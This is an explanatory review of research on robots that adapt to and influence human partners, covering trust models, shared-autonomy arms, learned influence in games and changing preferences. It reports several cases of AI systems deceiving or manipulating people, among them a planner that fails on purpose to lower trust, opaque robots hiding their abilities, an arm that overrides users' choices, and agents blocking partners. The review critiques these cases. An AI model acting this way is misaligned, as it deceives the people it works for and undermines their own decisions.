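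*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) also divides the state into visible and hidden parts, but the hidden part is the person's trust, which changes with how well the robot performs. This gives the robot a reason to account for trust, which the table-carrying robot did not have.

People who meet the same robot many times also form a view of how easily it gives in. If a robot always yields after two refusals, regular partners learn to refuse twice. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, studied this with a simulated self-driving car that repeatedly merged into a person's lane. The hidden state includes the person's belief about whether the car will yield, which changes from one encounter to the next. Thirty people drove against three versions of the car, for 20 merges each. One version was predictable and accommodating,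 one kept people uncertain so that they would hold back, and one switched between the two.

Drivers pushed ahead of the accommodating car more and more as they learned what it would do. But they trusted it most, with a median rating of 5 out of 7, against 3 for the switching car and 2 for the unpredictable one. Mun and colleagues present the switching car as a way to keep influence while preserving trust. It kept drivers from pushing ahead about as well as the unpredictable car, but a median of 3 is still on the distrustful side of the scale. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports that, in simulation, robots that ignore such long-term changes can influence people at first but then struggle to maintain that influence.

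### Who is right about the table?

In all of these models, the robot treats a refusal as evidence about the person. In the table task, a refusal lowers the robot's estimate of α but does not change the 20 points for turning the table clockwise. However, people sometimes refuse because they have seen something the robot hasn't, such as the trolley parked behind the door. The robot would try clockwise once or twice more and, if it then gave in, record its partner as stubborn. The result would be worse with a very adaptable person, who would drop their objection and help swing the table into the trolley.

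The designer has decided in advance that clockwise is better. The experiment assumed this because of the view from HERB's camera, which is a good reason as far as it goes. But the robot's mental model ends up determining the plan, and a person who switches to that plan may never learn the reason for it, so they do not necessarily share the robot's understanding of the task.

Nikolaidis and colleagues mention that, in tasks people repeat, the robot could also go along with the person's direction, fail to find the door, and let the person see the problem. That would require a model in which the person can learn from what happens as well as give in or refuse. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) presents such a model, in which α is the probability that the person learns what one of the robot's actions can achieve.

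## What if the person learns only part of what the robot can do?

In the bounded-memory model, a person either switches to the robot's way of doing the task or keeps their own. People often do something in between, watching what happens when the robot tries something and then changing their own part of the task without copying the robot. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Nikolaidis, Nath, Procaccia and Srinivasa, models this kind of learning, which it calls partial adaptation.

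In the example, a person and a robot clear a table several times. The person puts two cups in a blue bin while the robot puts two bottles in a red one. The robot has two limitations that the person does not know about. It cannot tell where a nearby green bin is, so when it reaches for a bottle it may push that bin into the blue one and knock the cups off the table. It is also too weak to lift the farther bottle when it is full of water, and its software stops the arm if it tries. The person could prevent both problems by moving a bin and emptying the bottle, but has no reason to do either until something goes wrong.

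### A payoff table that only the robot knows

The model is a game in which both players always receive the same reward. Here the reward is the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round.

| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the closer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
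| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In each round, the robot acts first by choosing a row. The person then makes their best response, the action they believe will earn the most. At the start their beliefs are wrong, so they only clear the cups whatever the robot does. Each time the robot plays a row, the person learns the true rewards in that row with probability α, and otherwise learns nothing. They learn nothing about the other rows, and they never forget a row they have learned.

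In the table-carrying task, α was a person's willingness to switch strategy, and the robot had to estimate it. Here, α is the chance that a person learns from one attempt, and the designer sets it in advance.

The assumption that a person learns a whole row at once is strong. Someone who has just watched the arm stop has seen one outcome, a reward of 0. To know about the reward of 4 at the other end of the row, they have to work out why the arm stopped and what would have helped.

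### When can the robot see what the person has learned?

The researchers analyse three versions of the game:

- The person learns from the robot's action before responding to it. The robot can tell from that round's reward whether they have learned.
- The person learns from the outcome, after responding. The robot finds out before the next round, for instance by asking.
- The person learns from the outcome, but the robot gets no direct evidence. It has to play the same row again and see how they respond.

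Planning is fast in the two versions where the robot can see what the person has learned. The researchers prove that if the person starts out knowing none of the rows, the robot should keep playing the first row it teaches them until the end, even if another row would give a higher reward.

Suppose a robot plans to teach the person about the closer bottle first and about both bottles later. Teaching about both bottles risks a bad round whenever it happens, but the person can use the lesson only in the rounds that remain. If the lesson is worth the risk with five rounds left, it is worth more with six. So the robot should teach about both bottles from the start, and a plan that works up from a lesser row to a better one can't be the best plan.

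So the planner can ignore every future in which the person learns several rows in turn, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of actions times the number of rounds. When the robot cannot see what the person has learned, each row may be untried, tried with an unknown result, or known to the person. Three actions then give 3³ = 27 possible states, and 20 actions give about 3.5 billion.

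### Why an early failure can pay off

The researchers set α at 0.9 and the number of rounds at three. Suppose the robot cannot see what the person has learned and tries for both bottles every time. The first attempt earns 0. In the second round, the person empties the bottle with probability 0.9, so the expected reward is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A person who did not learn from the first round can still learn from the second, so by the third round the probability that they have learned is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and the expected reward is 3.96.

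The same arithmetic gives the value of other plans.

| Robot's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bottles every time | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Closer bottle every time | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Idle every time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Closer bottle once, then both | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

A robot that assumes "complete adaptation" chooses the plan in the last row, which is the worst of the four. It expects the person to learn the whole payoff table from any attempt. So it reaches for the closer bottle first, which earns 1 instead of 0, and expects the person to empty the other bottle in the next round. It calculates the plan's value as 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. But the person has seen only the bins collide, so they move a bin and leave the bottle full.

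Failing early makes sense only if there is enough time to benefit and the person learns quickly. With two rounds instead of three, trying for both bottles is worth 3.6 and staying idle is worth 4. With three rounds, staying idle is the best plan if α is below about 0.63.

### The table-clearing experiment

Sixty people from a university campus cleared the table three times with a physical robot. For some, the robot's planning assumed that people learn one row at a time, and for the others it assumed that people adapt completely. The researchers also varied whether the robot could see what people had learned. When it could, the experimenter asked participants after each round what they would do if the robot repeated its action, and typed "learned" or "not learned" into the program.

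The robot that assumed row-by-row learning earned a mean reward 42 per cent higher than the other when neither could see what people had learned, and 52 per cent higher when both could. The effect of the assumption was significant (p < 0.001), but the effect of seeing what people had learned was not, as expected from the payoffs. A robot that can see would stay idle if its first failure taught the person nothing, but this raises its expected total only from 7.56 to 7.6.

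The percentages are less impressive than they look because the comparison robot followed a bad plan. According to the payoff table, that plan should do worse than never moving. An idle robot would have been a harder baseline to beat, but the experiment did not include one.

The second-round predictions were wrong in both groups. Of the ten people whose robot assumed complete adaptation and could not observe what they had learned, six left the bottle full, so the reward was far below the robot's prediction. The other four emptied it, although they had not seen the robot fail to lift it. Two of them said they had time to do it before the robot got there.

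Of the 11 people in the matching group with the other robot, 73 per cent had learned to empty the bottle by the second round, against the assumed 90 per cent. Even that figure may overstate what the failure taught them. Three of the 11 had emptied the bottle in the first round, also because they had time to spare. If those three emptied it again in the second round, only five of the other eight, or 63 per cent, learned from the first failure, which is right at the break-even point. Everyone had learned by the third round, so by the payoff table those eight people would have averaged about 6.5 points, slightly more than the 6 from an idle robot. With so few people, this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the failure gained little over doing nothing in a task this short.

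The researchers also ran simulations with 1,000 random payoff tables. Planning for row-by-row learning was better over a wide range of task lengths, though the advantage shrank in long tasks, where people eventually learn everything. The simulated people learned one row at a time, as the model assumes, so the simulations can't show whether real people learn that way.

### Do people understand a failure when they see one?

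The experiment tested a failure together with an explanation. When the arm stopped, the experimenter told participants that the robot had failed, reported an error message about the motors exceeding their torque limits, and briefly explained how torque relates to distance and force. People who saw only a motionless arm might have learned more slowly, and the researchers note that α will differ between tasks and groups of people.

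Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, studied how much people understand from a robot's movements alone. In their method, when the robot's hand cannot make a movement, the rest of the arm makes it instead. If a cup is too heavy, the robot keeps hold of it and raises its elbow, as if straining to lift. It makes this movement quickly, returns more slowly, and repeats it twice. The researchers showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. With these movements, 95 per cent identified what the robot was trying to do, compared with 60 per cent when it repeated the failed action.

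People found the reason for the failure harder to identify. When they ranked five possible causes, the average position of the correct one improved from 3.0 to 2.0. This is a better result than the rank suggests, because one of the other causes, that the robot was not strong enough, was also a reasonable answer. In the table-clearing task, the reason is the most important thing to know, because a person who thinks the arm has crashed would see no need to empty the bottle.

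The simplest alternative is a spoken warning before the first round. If it taught people the last row as reliably as a failure does, the expected total would be 3.6 + 3.96 + 4.00, or about 11.6 points instead of 7.56. The researchers did not test this, although their experimenter already gave people part of this warning after each failure.

### When it pays to hide a limitation

A robot may also do better by revealing nothing. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) study games with a shared reward in which the person does not know how capable the robot is. In one task, a person and a robot arm take turns adding blocks to a tower. A "capable" robot can use any block, and a "confused" one can use only the small ones. In the best policy they computed for this task, both kinds of robot choose the same small blocks, so the person never finds out which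 kind they are working with.

In simulations, hiding the robot's type was more often the best policy when the task was short or the person learned slowly. The table-clearing payoffs follow the same pattern. With two rounds or a low α, the robot should stay idle and teach the person nothing.

Sagheb and colleagues compared this "opaque" robot with a "transparent" one, whose planning gave a bonus to actions that revealed its type. Thirteen people each built eight towers. Participants identified the robot's type correctly 48 per cent of the time with the opaque robot, no better than guessing, and 75 per cent with the transparent one. But they scored higher with the opaque robot (p < 0.001) and did not clearly prefer either. In an online driving game with 30 people, the opaque partner also led to higher scores overall, and preferences were again about equal.

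The scoring explains much of the tower result. The pair gained 0.5 points when they chose the same block and lost 0.5 when they did not, while a taller block added only 0.1, so being predictable was worth far more than being capable. If tall blocks had been worth more, people would have gained more from knowing what the robot could lift.

### Failing on purpose without saying so

When the robot reaches for both bottles in the first round, its payoff table shows that the attempt will fail. The researchers call this failing intentionally. The person correctly learns that the robot can't lift the full bottle. But the attempt looks honest, and nobody tells the person that the robot is making it for their benefit, so they could reasonably conclude that the robot doesn't know what it can lift.

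*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a robot that deliberately fails at things it can do. The robot is clearing a table that holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, and the person can step in and move any object themselves. In this scenario, the robot drops the glass 90 per cent of the time. It reaches for the can first. If the person lets it, the robot infers that they trust it too much. It then fails at the bottles on purpose, so that the person is worried enough to intervene when it reaches for the glass.

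Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one designed to maximise trust. No real person worked with the robot that failed deliberately. The researchers explain that their arm cannot speak. This matters because, by their scoring, a robot that could ask the person to take the glass, and then cleared everything else, would earn 2.9 points.

Both robots make the person more careful. The person with the full bottle ends up with a more accurate model of the robot, while the person with the wine glass is right to intervene but now falsely believes that the robot has trouble with plastic bottles. The trust model assumes that people do not expect a robot to deceive them, an assumption that would become less accurate as people discovered the deception.

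*Designing with Fallibility* (Muravyov and Cila, 2026) discusses Sætra's term "strategic robot failure", which means engineering apparent mistakes to serve a hidden objective, and Sætra's warning about its ethical implications. The wine-glass robot fits that description exactly. The bottle robot fits it less well because its limitation is real, but its objective is still hidden. A designer could easily fix this by having the robot announce that it is about to show the person something it can't do.

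Failing may also do harm that isn't counted in the payoff table. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal point out in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* that repeated failures can undermine people's trust in a robot and their view of its intelligence. In the data behind the trust model, which came from 222 people watching videos, trust fell after failures, and fell further when it had been high. In the table-clearing game, the only penalty for a failed attempt is that objects are left on the table. If an early failure also made people stop the robot from doing things it does well, that failure would be worth less than 7.56 points.

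### Who filled in the payoff table?

The model depends on the robot already having the true payoffs. The researchers base this assumption on earlier work on security games, in which experts specified the rewards for both sides. In the table-clearing task, the robot doesn't know where the green bin is, yet its payoff table includes the result of hitting it. The designers had worked out beforehand what would go wrong and put it in the table.

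The person therefore learns from the robot, but the robot does not learn from the person. This reverses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human knows the reward and the robot has to learn it. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the person's reward function as changing to match the robot's. But the payoffs combine a fact about the robot with a decision by the designers. The person can see that a full bottle stops the arm by watching it. The designers decided that only the number of objects in the bins should count, and no number of failed attempts can show that this decision is right.

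Suppose the person knows why the arm stopped, but leaves the bottle full because someone is coming back to drink the water. The payoff table has no entry for that. If the robot asks what they would do next time and they say they would leave the bottle alone, the program records "not learned". If the robot doesn't ask, it reaches for the full bottle again to give them another chance to learn.

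## When does the robot give way, and when does it steer the person?

When a person and a robot carry a table together, it moves only if both turn it the same way. If the person never gives in, the robot has to follow or the job never ends, so a robot that maximises task reward will yield to a stubborn person even if nobody has programmed it to respect that person's wishes. A robot arm steered with a joystick doesn't need the person's cooperation, because its motors do all the moving. If its reward depends only on the task, its best policy is to ignore the joystick and go straight for the object with the highest reward.

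In shared autonomy, a person and a robot's software control one machine together, such as a robotic arm for someone with limited use of their own. An earlier system assumed that users always choose the right object. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* challenges that assumption, because a user may steer the arm into an unstable grasp or stack something heavy on something fragile. The researchers wanted an arm that sometimes resists the user but gives way if the user insists.

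### A price on disagreement

The reward function has an added penalty, C, which applies at every step on which the robot seems to be heading for a different object from the one the person wants. When the robot reaches an object, it gets the points for that object, whether or not the person wanted it.

In an invented example, the robot's preferred object is worth 10 points, the person's is worth 7, and each takes five steps to reach. If the person never switches, the robot earns 10 − 5C points by overriding them.

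| Penalty per step | Value of overriding | Value of yielding | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | Overrides |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7 | Overrides |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | Yields |

The break-even penalty is (10 − 7)/5 = 0.6. With no penalty, the robot overrides everyone, however long they resist.

The calculation changes if the person might switch, because the penalty stops once they do. Suppose C is 1 and α, the probability that the person switches after each step of disagreement, is 0.5. The expected number of steps in disagreement is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 1.94, so heading for the robot's object is worth about 8.06 and the robot holds its course. It does so for anyone whose α is above about 0.26 and yields to anyone whose α is lower.

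In the experiment, the two objects were worth 11 and 10 points and the penalty, C, was 0.32. Nikolaidis and colleagues later tested other values of C in simulation. Below 0.32, the robot ignored its user completely. At 0.45 or more, it almost always went to the user's object. This whole change happened within about 0.13 of a point, and the experiment used the value at the bottom of that range. Even at 0.32, completely stubborn simulated users sometimes ended up at the robot's object because they happened to steer straight ahead at first. By the time the robot recognised them as stubborn, it was so close to its own object that it carried on.

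The researchers describe the penalty as a way to keep the user's trust. But C measures only disagreement, and the model does not relate values of C to how much trust a person would lose.

### Inferring the goal and the stubbornness together

In the table task, one push shows which way a person wants to turn. A joystick push is more ambiguous, because pushing forward could mean the object on the left or the one on the right, and people overshoot or push the wrong way by accident. The robot has to infer both the person's goal and their α from the same pushes, so it keeps a probability for every combination of the two.

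Suppose there are two bottles, and the robot thinks that people either never switch (α = 0) or switch half the time (α = 0.5). It gives each of the four combinations of α and preferred bottle a probability of 0.25. The arm then moves clearly to the right, and half of the flexible people who wanted the left bottle change their minds. The person then pushes left. People do this 90 per cent of the time if they now want the left bottle, and 10 per cent of the time, by mistake, if they now want the right one.

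| Kind of person | Probability before the push | Chance of a left push | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches, wants left | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Never switches, wants right | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| May switch, now wants left | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| May switch, now wants right | 0.375 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The push makes the robot 84 per cent sure that the person wants the left bottle. It also raises, from 0.5 to 0.63, the probability the robot gives to the person never switching. A robot that could see people's goals directly would have raised it to 0.67, so allowing for slips makes the robot a little slower to conclude that someone is stubborn.

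The person also has to work out the robot's goal. In the model, their probability of switching is α times the probability they assign to the arm heading for the other bottle. If the arm moves straight ahead and could be going for either bottle, someone with an α of 0.5 has only a 0.25 chance of switching. The person is therefore more likely to switch if the arm moves clearly toward the other bottle.

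### The two-bottle experiment

The researchers recruited 51 people to clear two bottles off a table with a real arm. After two practice sessions, each person said which bottle they wanted the arm to pick up first. The researchers then made the other bottle the better one, whichever it was. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots:

- The fixed robot always went for the bottle that the researchers had made the better one.
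- The one-way robot inferred which bottle the person wanted and helped them get it.
- The mutually adaptive robot used the penalty and the joint inference, and its model assumed that people remember only the previous step (*k* = 1).

Of the 16 people who worked with the mutually adaptive robot, 9 (56 per cent) guided it to the robot's bottle on the last run, and 12 did so at least once. Only one of those who changed gave a reason unrelated to the robot. Of the 17 people who worked with the one-way robot, 15 kept to their own bottle throughout. The 56 per cent is close to the 57 per cent who gave in to the table-carrying robot.

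The mutually adaptive team scored higher than the one-way team (p = 0.001) and lower than the fixed one (p < 0.001). Performance was measured only by points for the bottle reached, and the researchers gave more points to the bottle each person had not chosen. The difference in points was meant to represent a real difference, such as one bottle being too heavy, but the bottles stood in symmetrical positions and neither was actually better for the person. The scores therefore measure how often people ended up with the robot's choice.

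Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 with the mutually adaptive robot, significantly higher than with the fixed robot (p = 0.010). People also felt they had collaborated better (p = 0.017). Neither rating differed significantly from the one-way robot's, although with groups of 16 and 17 people, a moderate loss of trust could easily have gone undetected.

The comparison with the fixed robot also has a problem. The researchers told people in the mutual and one-way groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow them, but they do not report warning the people whose robot would ignore them completely. Some of the lower trust in the fixed robot may have come from surprise.

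### Planning with trust

A penalty for disagreement represents trust only crudely, and Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest modelling trust directly. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* does this for the table with the three bottles, the can and the wine glass, where the robot reaches for one object at a time and the person may step in.

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
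|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trust is a hidden number from 1 to 7. It tends to rise when the robot succeeds, and it determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed with each object. If *b* is that likelihood, the person leaves the robot alone with probability

S(*b* × reward for success + (1 − *b*) × reward for failure), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

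Someone who is 60 per cent confident in the robot would let it take a bottle 65 per cent of the time, but the wine glass only 14 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent confidence, they would let it take the glass 86 per cent of the time. The robot should therefore start with the bottles and leave the glass until the person has seen it succeed. A robot that assumes people's confidence never changes starts with the glass, because the glass brings the highest reward.

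The researchers compared these two robots online, with 201 people who watched videos, and in the laboratory, with 20 people and a real robot arm. The robot never failed in either experiment.

| Trust-aware robot compared with the other | Online | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| People stepped in for the can | 54% less often | Never |
| People stepped in for the glass | 31% less often | 71% less often |
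| Higher total reward | p = 0.006 | p = 0.004 |

Both robots would score 8 points if nobody stepped in (apart from a tiny discount for delay), so the trust-aware robot's whole advantage came from people interfering less. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trust-aware robot gained by reaching for the glass after people had already seen several successes.

Much of this may not have required a model of trust. A robot following the rule "safe objects first" would behave in much the same way, but the researchers did not test one. Including trust improved the model's predictions of what people did only slightly (a log-likelihood of −153.4, against −156.4 without it), even though it added parameters.

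The researchers gave the robot accurate success rates for each object. If they had overestimated its skill with glasses, the robot would have used the easy bottles to win people's trust and then broken the glass. When they programmed in a 90 per cent chance of dropping the glass, the planner lowered people's trust instead, partly by having the robot fail on purpose.

Evidence that a robot kept or raised people's trust does not show that its guidance helped them. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people work with a small talking robot to solve puzzles about a missing laboratory robot. One version offered encouragement and help when it detected frustration or hesitation, while the other mostly waited for questions. People trusted the encouraging version more, but their answers were not reliably more accurate. The study was a small pilot in which dropouts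 upset the random assignment, so its results are only suggestive.

### Asking people openly

A robot can openly try to change a person's mind by speaking. When the table-carrying robot said "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone did. Saying that it knew the best way was less effective. People who received the order often came up with their own reasons for it, telling Nikolaidis and colleagues that the robot "wanted to see the doorway" or that it was easier for them to move than for the robot. The guess about the doorway was right, although the robot had never mentioned it.

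In the data that the researchers used to build the model, the robot's claim to know best had the least effect on the stubborn people it was meant to persuade. People who were already fairly willing to switch became very willing after hearing it, while some of the stubborn ones did not change. The researchers contrast this with earlier work on self-driving cars, in which the car said it was braking for an obstacle ahead that the driver could see.

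Nikolaidis and colleagues also give reasons not to rely on speech. Factories are noisy, and a designer has to write a phrase for every action the robot might request. When a robot talks, people also expect it to have more physical skill than it does. People's willingness to obey a robot is also a risk. The researchers cite an experiment with a simulated fire alarm in which people followed an emergency guide robot even after watching it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

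### Robots that learn to steer

In the models described so far, a designer wrote down the modes and decided what would make a person switch. A robot can also learn from experience how to influence its partner.

In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) trained a robot arm to block shots in air hockey. Its opponent, another arm, always aimed away from where the robot had last blocked. One neural network compressed each round into eight numbers representing the opponent's next strategy, and a second used those numbers to predict what would happen in the next round. Better predictions meant that the numbers captured the strategy more accurately. The robot then learned a policy that maximised its reward over many rounds, accounting for how its blocks would change the opponent's next shot.

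By the end of training, the robot blocked 91 per cent of shots, compared with 44 per cent for a standard learning algorithm. Xie and colleagues had also given it a bonus for blocks on the left. The robot learned to block in places that led the opponent to aim the next shot left, which raised the share of shots aimed there from about a third to 41 per cent. A long-term reward and an opponent who reacted to its blocks were enough for the robot to learn this, without any reward for influencing the opponent.

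The influencing policy worked only against the other robot. It blocked shots with the edge of the paddle, which failed when people shot less precisely, so Xie and colleagues tested a version without influence against one human expert. That version blocked 29 of the expert's 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for the standard algorithm.

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) showed that a program could influence people in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players make and deliver soup. The program learned only from recordings of people playing together, but it could combine pieces of different recordings into a tactic that no player had used. In some recordings, a player put down a plate they had picked up by mistake. In others, a player noticed a nearby plate and picked it up. The program learned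 to leave a plate beside its partner, who then dropped an onion and served the soup.

In another version, soups made only of tomatoes earned double. The program blocked its partner whenever they headed for the onions, and stopped once they seemed to be going for tomatoes. Ten people played with the trained programs, and the program that tracked its partner's strategy scored highest. With a scripted partner that always chose onions, all the programs scored about the same, which is good evidence that the gain came from changing what people did. Hong and colleagues also report that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because the first soup takes time to cook.

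Hong and colleagues describe their method as a way to improve "suboptimal" human behaviour. But people playing for the standard score have no reason to prefer tomatoes. They look suboptimal because the researchers changed the scoring and programmed the agent to act on the change. Telling people that tomato soup was worth double might have worked faster than blocking the onions. The researchers call influence a "double-edged sword", since an agent with the wrong objective will push people towards worse choices, and they recommend making agents uncertain about their objectives.

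### When preferences change

A person who gives up on the onions has changed strategy, but probably doesn't care about onions. Influence can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this. The reward function R_θ depends on θ, the person's current state of mind, and the transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) include how the machine's actions change θ.

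In their example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would hate the first exposure, scoring it −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is positive from the third exposure onward. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while the converted Bob would want it to continue. No policy is best by both standards, and the mathematics doesn't determine which Bob's preferences should count.

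Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to that question and find a flaw in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any influence pays if they approve of it afterwards |
| The person's at the start | The AI may hold them to wishes they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on these, and may still influence them |
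| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often the AI can do nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | Some influence still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the AI may still move people away from it |
| All those they could come to have, each compared with inaction | Often only inaction passes |

The joystick arm combines two rows of this table. The designer chose the points for the bottles as the correct evaluation. The penalty depends on what the person wants at each moment, so the robot scores higher when they change their minds. In the five-step example with a penalty of 1, the robot avoids losing 4 points if the person switches after the first step. The penalty was supposed to make the robot considerate, and it does protect people who never change their minds, but with everyone else it also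 rewards the robot for getting them to stop objecting.

A robot that plans less far ahead has less incentive to influence the person. Xie and colleagues stopped this influence in air hockey by having the robot maximise only the current round's reward. But Carroll and colleagues show that planning less far ahead doesn't always help, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans further ahead has more reason to avoid it.

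The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could come to have,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as that state of mind would judge it. Bob's system fails this test, because the original Bob prefers that it do nothing. For an assistive arm, however, the test may be too easy to pass. A person who can't reach either bottle might prefer the wrong one to none, so the arm could overrule them and still count as desirable. A fairer comparison would be with the same arm following the joystick.

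None of the robot experiments in this section measured whether people's preferences had changed. The people who switched bottles may have come to prefer the robot's choice, or they may just have stopped resisting it.

### Who decides what counts as help?

Steering is most justified when the robot has information the person lacks, such as that a grasp on a bottle will slip. A robot that always obeys would let the bottle fall. The mutually adaptive arm tries to prevent this but usually gives way to people who insist, and people trusted it more than the arm that never gave way. Hong and colleagues compare such a robot to a coach.

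However, the designer decides what the robot steers people toward. Nikolaidis and colleagues chose the points for the bottles and the value of C, and Hong and colleagues decided that tomatoes were worth more. Each study measured improvement by the standard its researchers had set. If the left bottle had held someone's medicine, the same scoring would still have led the arm to steer them to the right-hand bottle, and the experiment would have recorded a success.

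Recent papers differ on when such influence is manipulation. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), which draws on a literature review and focus groups, treats persuasion and nudging by robots as manipulation that undermines people's ability to decide for themselves, especially when they don't notice it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) holds that whether influence is manipulation depends on whose interests it serves, so researchers have to judge it against the user's goals as well as the designer's. The second standard is more practical, because any robot that shares a task with a person will influence them. The two-bottle experiment doesn't provide enough information to apply that standard, because it recorded which bottle people wanted but not why, and so can't show whether the robot's choice served them.

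Steering can also conflict with the person's awareness of what the robot will do. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) found that robots kept their influence longer if they deliberately made their actions harder to anticipate. A robot that keeps its influence this way gives up the predictability that makes it a good teammate.

One alternative is to let the user decide more. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked people how much in control they would feel with household robots at four levels of autonomy. The answers depended mainly on whether the robot acted on its own and whether a third party had programmed or operated it. A robot that users had programmed themselves largely preserved their sense of control, even though it then acted autonomously. In the joystick arm's case, strangers had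 made the robot's choice of bottle.

Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest varying the penalty C over the course of a task, and the user could set it. Someone might choose a low penalty for grasps, so that the arm corrects a grip that is about to slip, and a high one for the choice of bottle, so that the arm doesn't overrule them about which medicine they want.

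## Does adaptation last across rounds, days and tasks?

People who share a home or a workbench with a robot interact with it over many days. The experiments with the table and the two bottles took a few minutes each, and the robot treated α, the probability that a person switches to its way of doing the task, as fixed for that time. If α also stays the same across days and tasks, a robot could learn it once and rely on it for years, but if α changes, using the previous day's estimate may be worse than having none.

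Nikolaidis and colleagues ran two follow-ups to the table-carrying experiment to test whether adaptation lasts. The first repeated the task, and the second moved the same people to a different one.

### Turning the table again

In the first follow-up, 43 people turned the table four times with the mutually adaptive robot. All of them had initially preferred the direction opposite to the robot's goal. After the second turn, the researchers reset the robot's belief about α, so it tried again to persuade people who had already refused. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness, and their own confidence that they could complete the task, at the start and after each turn.

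The researchers expected that a robot that gave in would earn people's trust, and that people who trusted it would be more willing to adapt. Trust did rise among the people who had refused to adapt (p < 0.001), although there was no comparison group, and some of the rise may only be low initial ratings drifting back towards the average. But only three of the 23 people who refused in the first two turns (13 per cent) switched in the last two. The 20 who had adapted all kept turning the table the robot's way, so the share of people following the robot went from 47 to 53 per cent, which is not a significant change.

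The 20 participants who kept going clockwise no longer disagreed with the robot, so their behavior reveals little about whether α is stable. The experiment therefore retested α only in the people who had refused.

In the first two turns, people were more likely to adapt if they began with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves. When the robot gave in, the refusers' trust went up, but so did their self-confidence (p = 0.033), because they had just finished the job their own way. Nikolaidis and colleagues think this confidence kept the refusers from switching despite their extra trust. They suggest testing people whose confidence has dropped, for instance after a limited explanation or a staged failure. That experiment would be useful, but a robot would be a poor teammate if it made its partners doubt themselves to get them to follow it.

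The reset also matters because without it, the robot would probably have given in to most of the refusers immediately. They ended the first half with an average estimated α of 0.16, and in the earlier worked example, the robot stopped insisting once its average estimate fell below about 0.23. Giving in immediately would have saved time, but the robot would never have discovered the three who were now willing to switch.

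### From the table to the hallway

In the second task, a person and the robot walked towards each other down a hallway. Each participant chose a side, and the researchers programmed the robot with the same preferred side. If both moved to that side, the person saw a message about it and could stay or switch. The task ended when they were on opposite sides.

The researchers first had 65 people do only the hallway task, and 48 per cent gave way to the robot. They then had 58 new people turn the table twice before doing the hallway task, and again reset the robot's belief in between.

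| What people had done before | Number of people | Gave way in the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted at the table | 34 | 50% |
| Refused at the table | 24 | 21% |
| Nothing (hallway task only) | 65 | 48% |

The group sizes of 34 and 24 are the ones that fit the paper's percentages and regression. Of the people who refused at the table, 79 per cent also refused in the hallway. The difference between the first two rows is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but behaviour at the table explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in behaviour in the hallway. Predictions of who would give way, based on behaviour at the table, were right about 62 per cent of the time. Guessing that everyone would refuse would have been just as accurate, because 36 of the 58 did.

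Several participants who refused to give way in both tasks explained their choice by what they had learned about the robot. One wrote that the robot had switched in the table task, "and I thought it would this time too". Another stood their ground because they expected that the robot "would eventually figure it out". Among the people who gave way in both tasks, 47 per cent said they did so because of the robot's behaviour.

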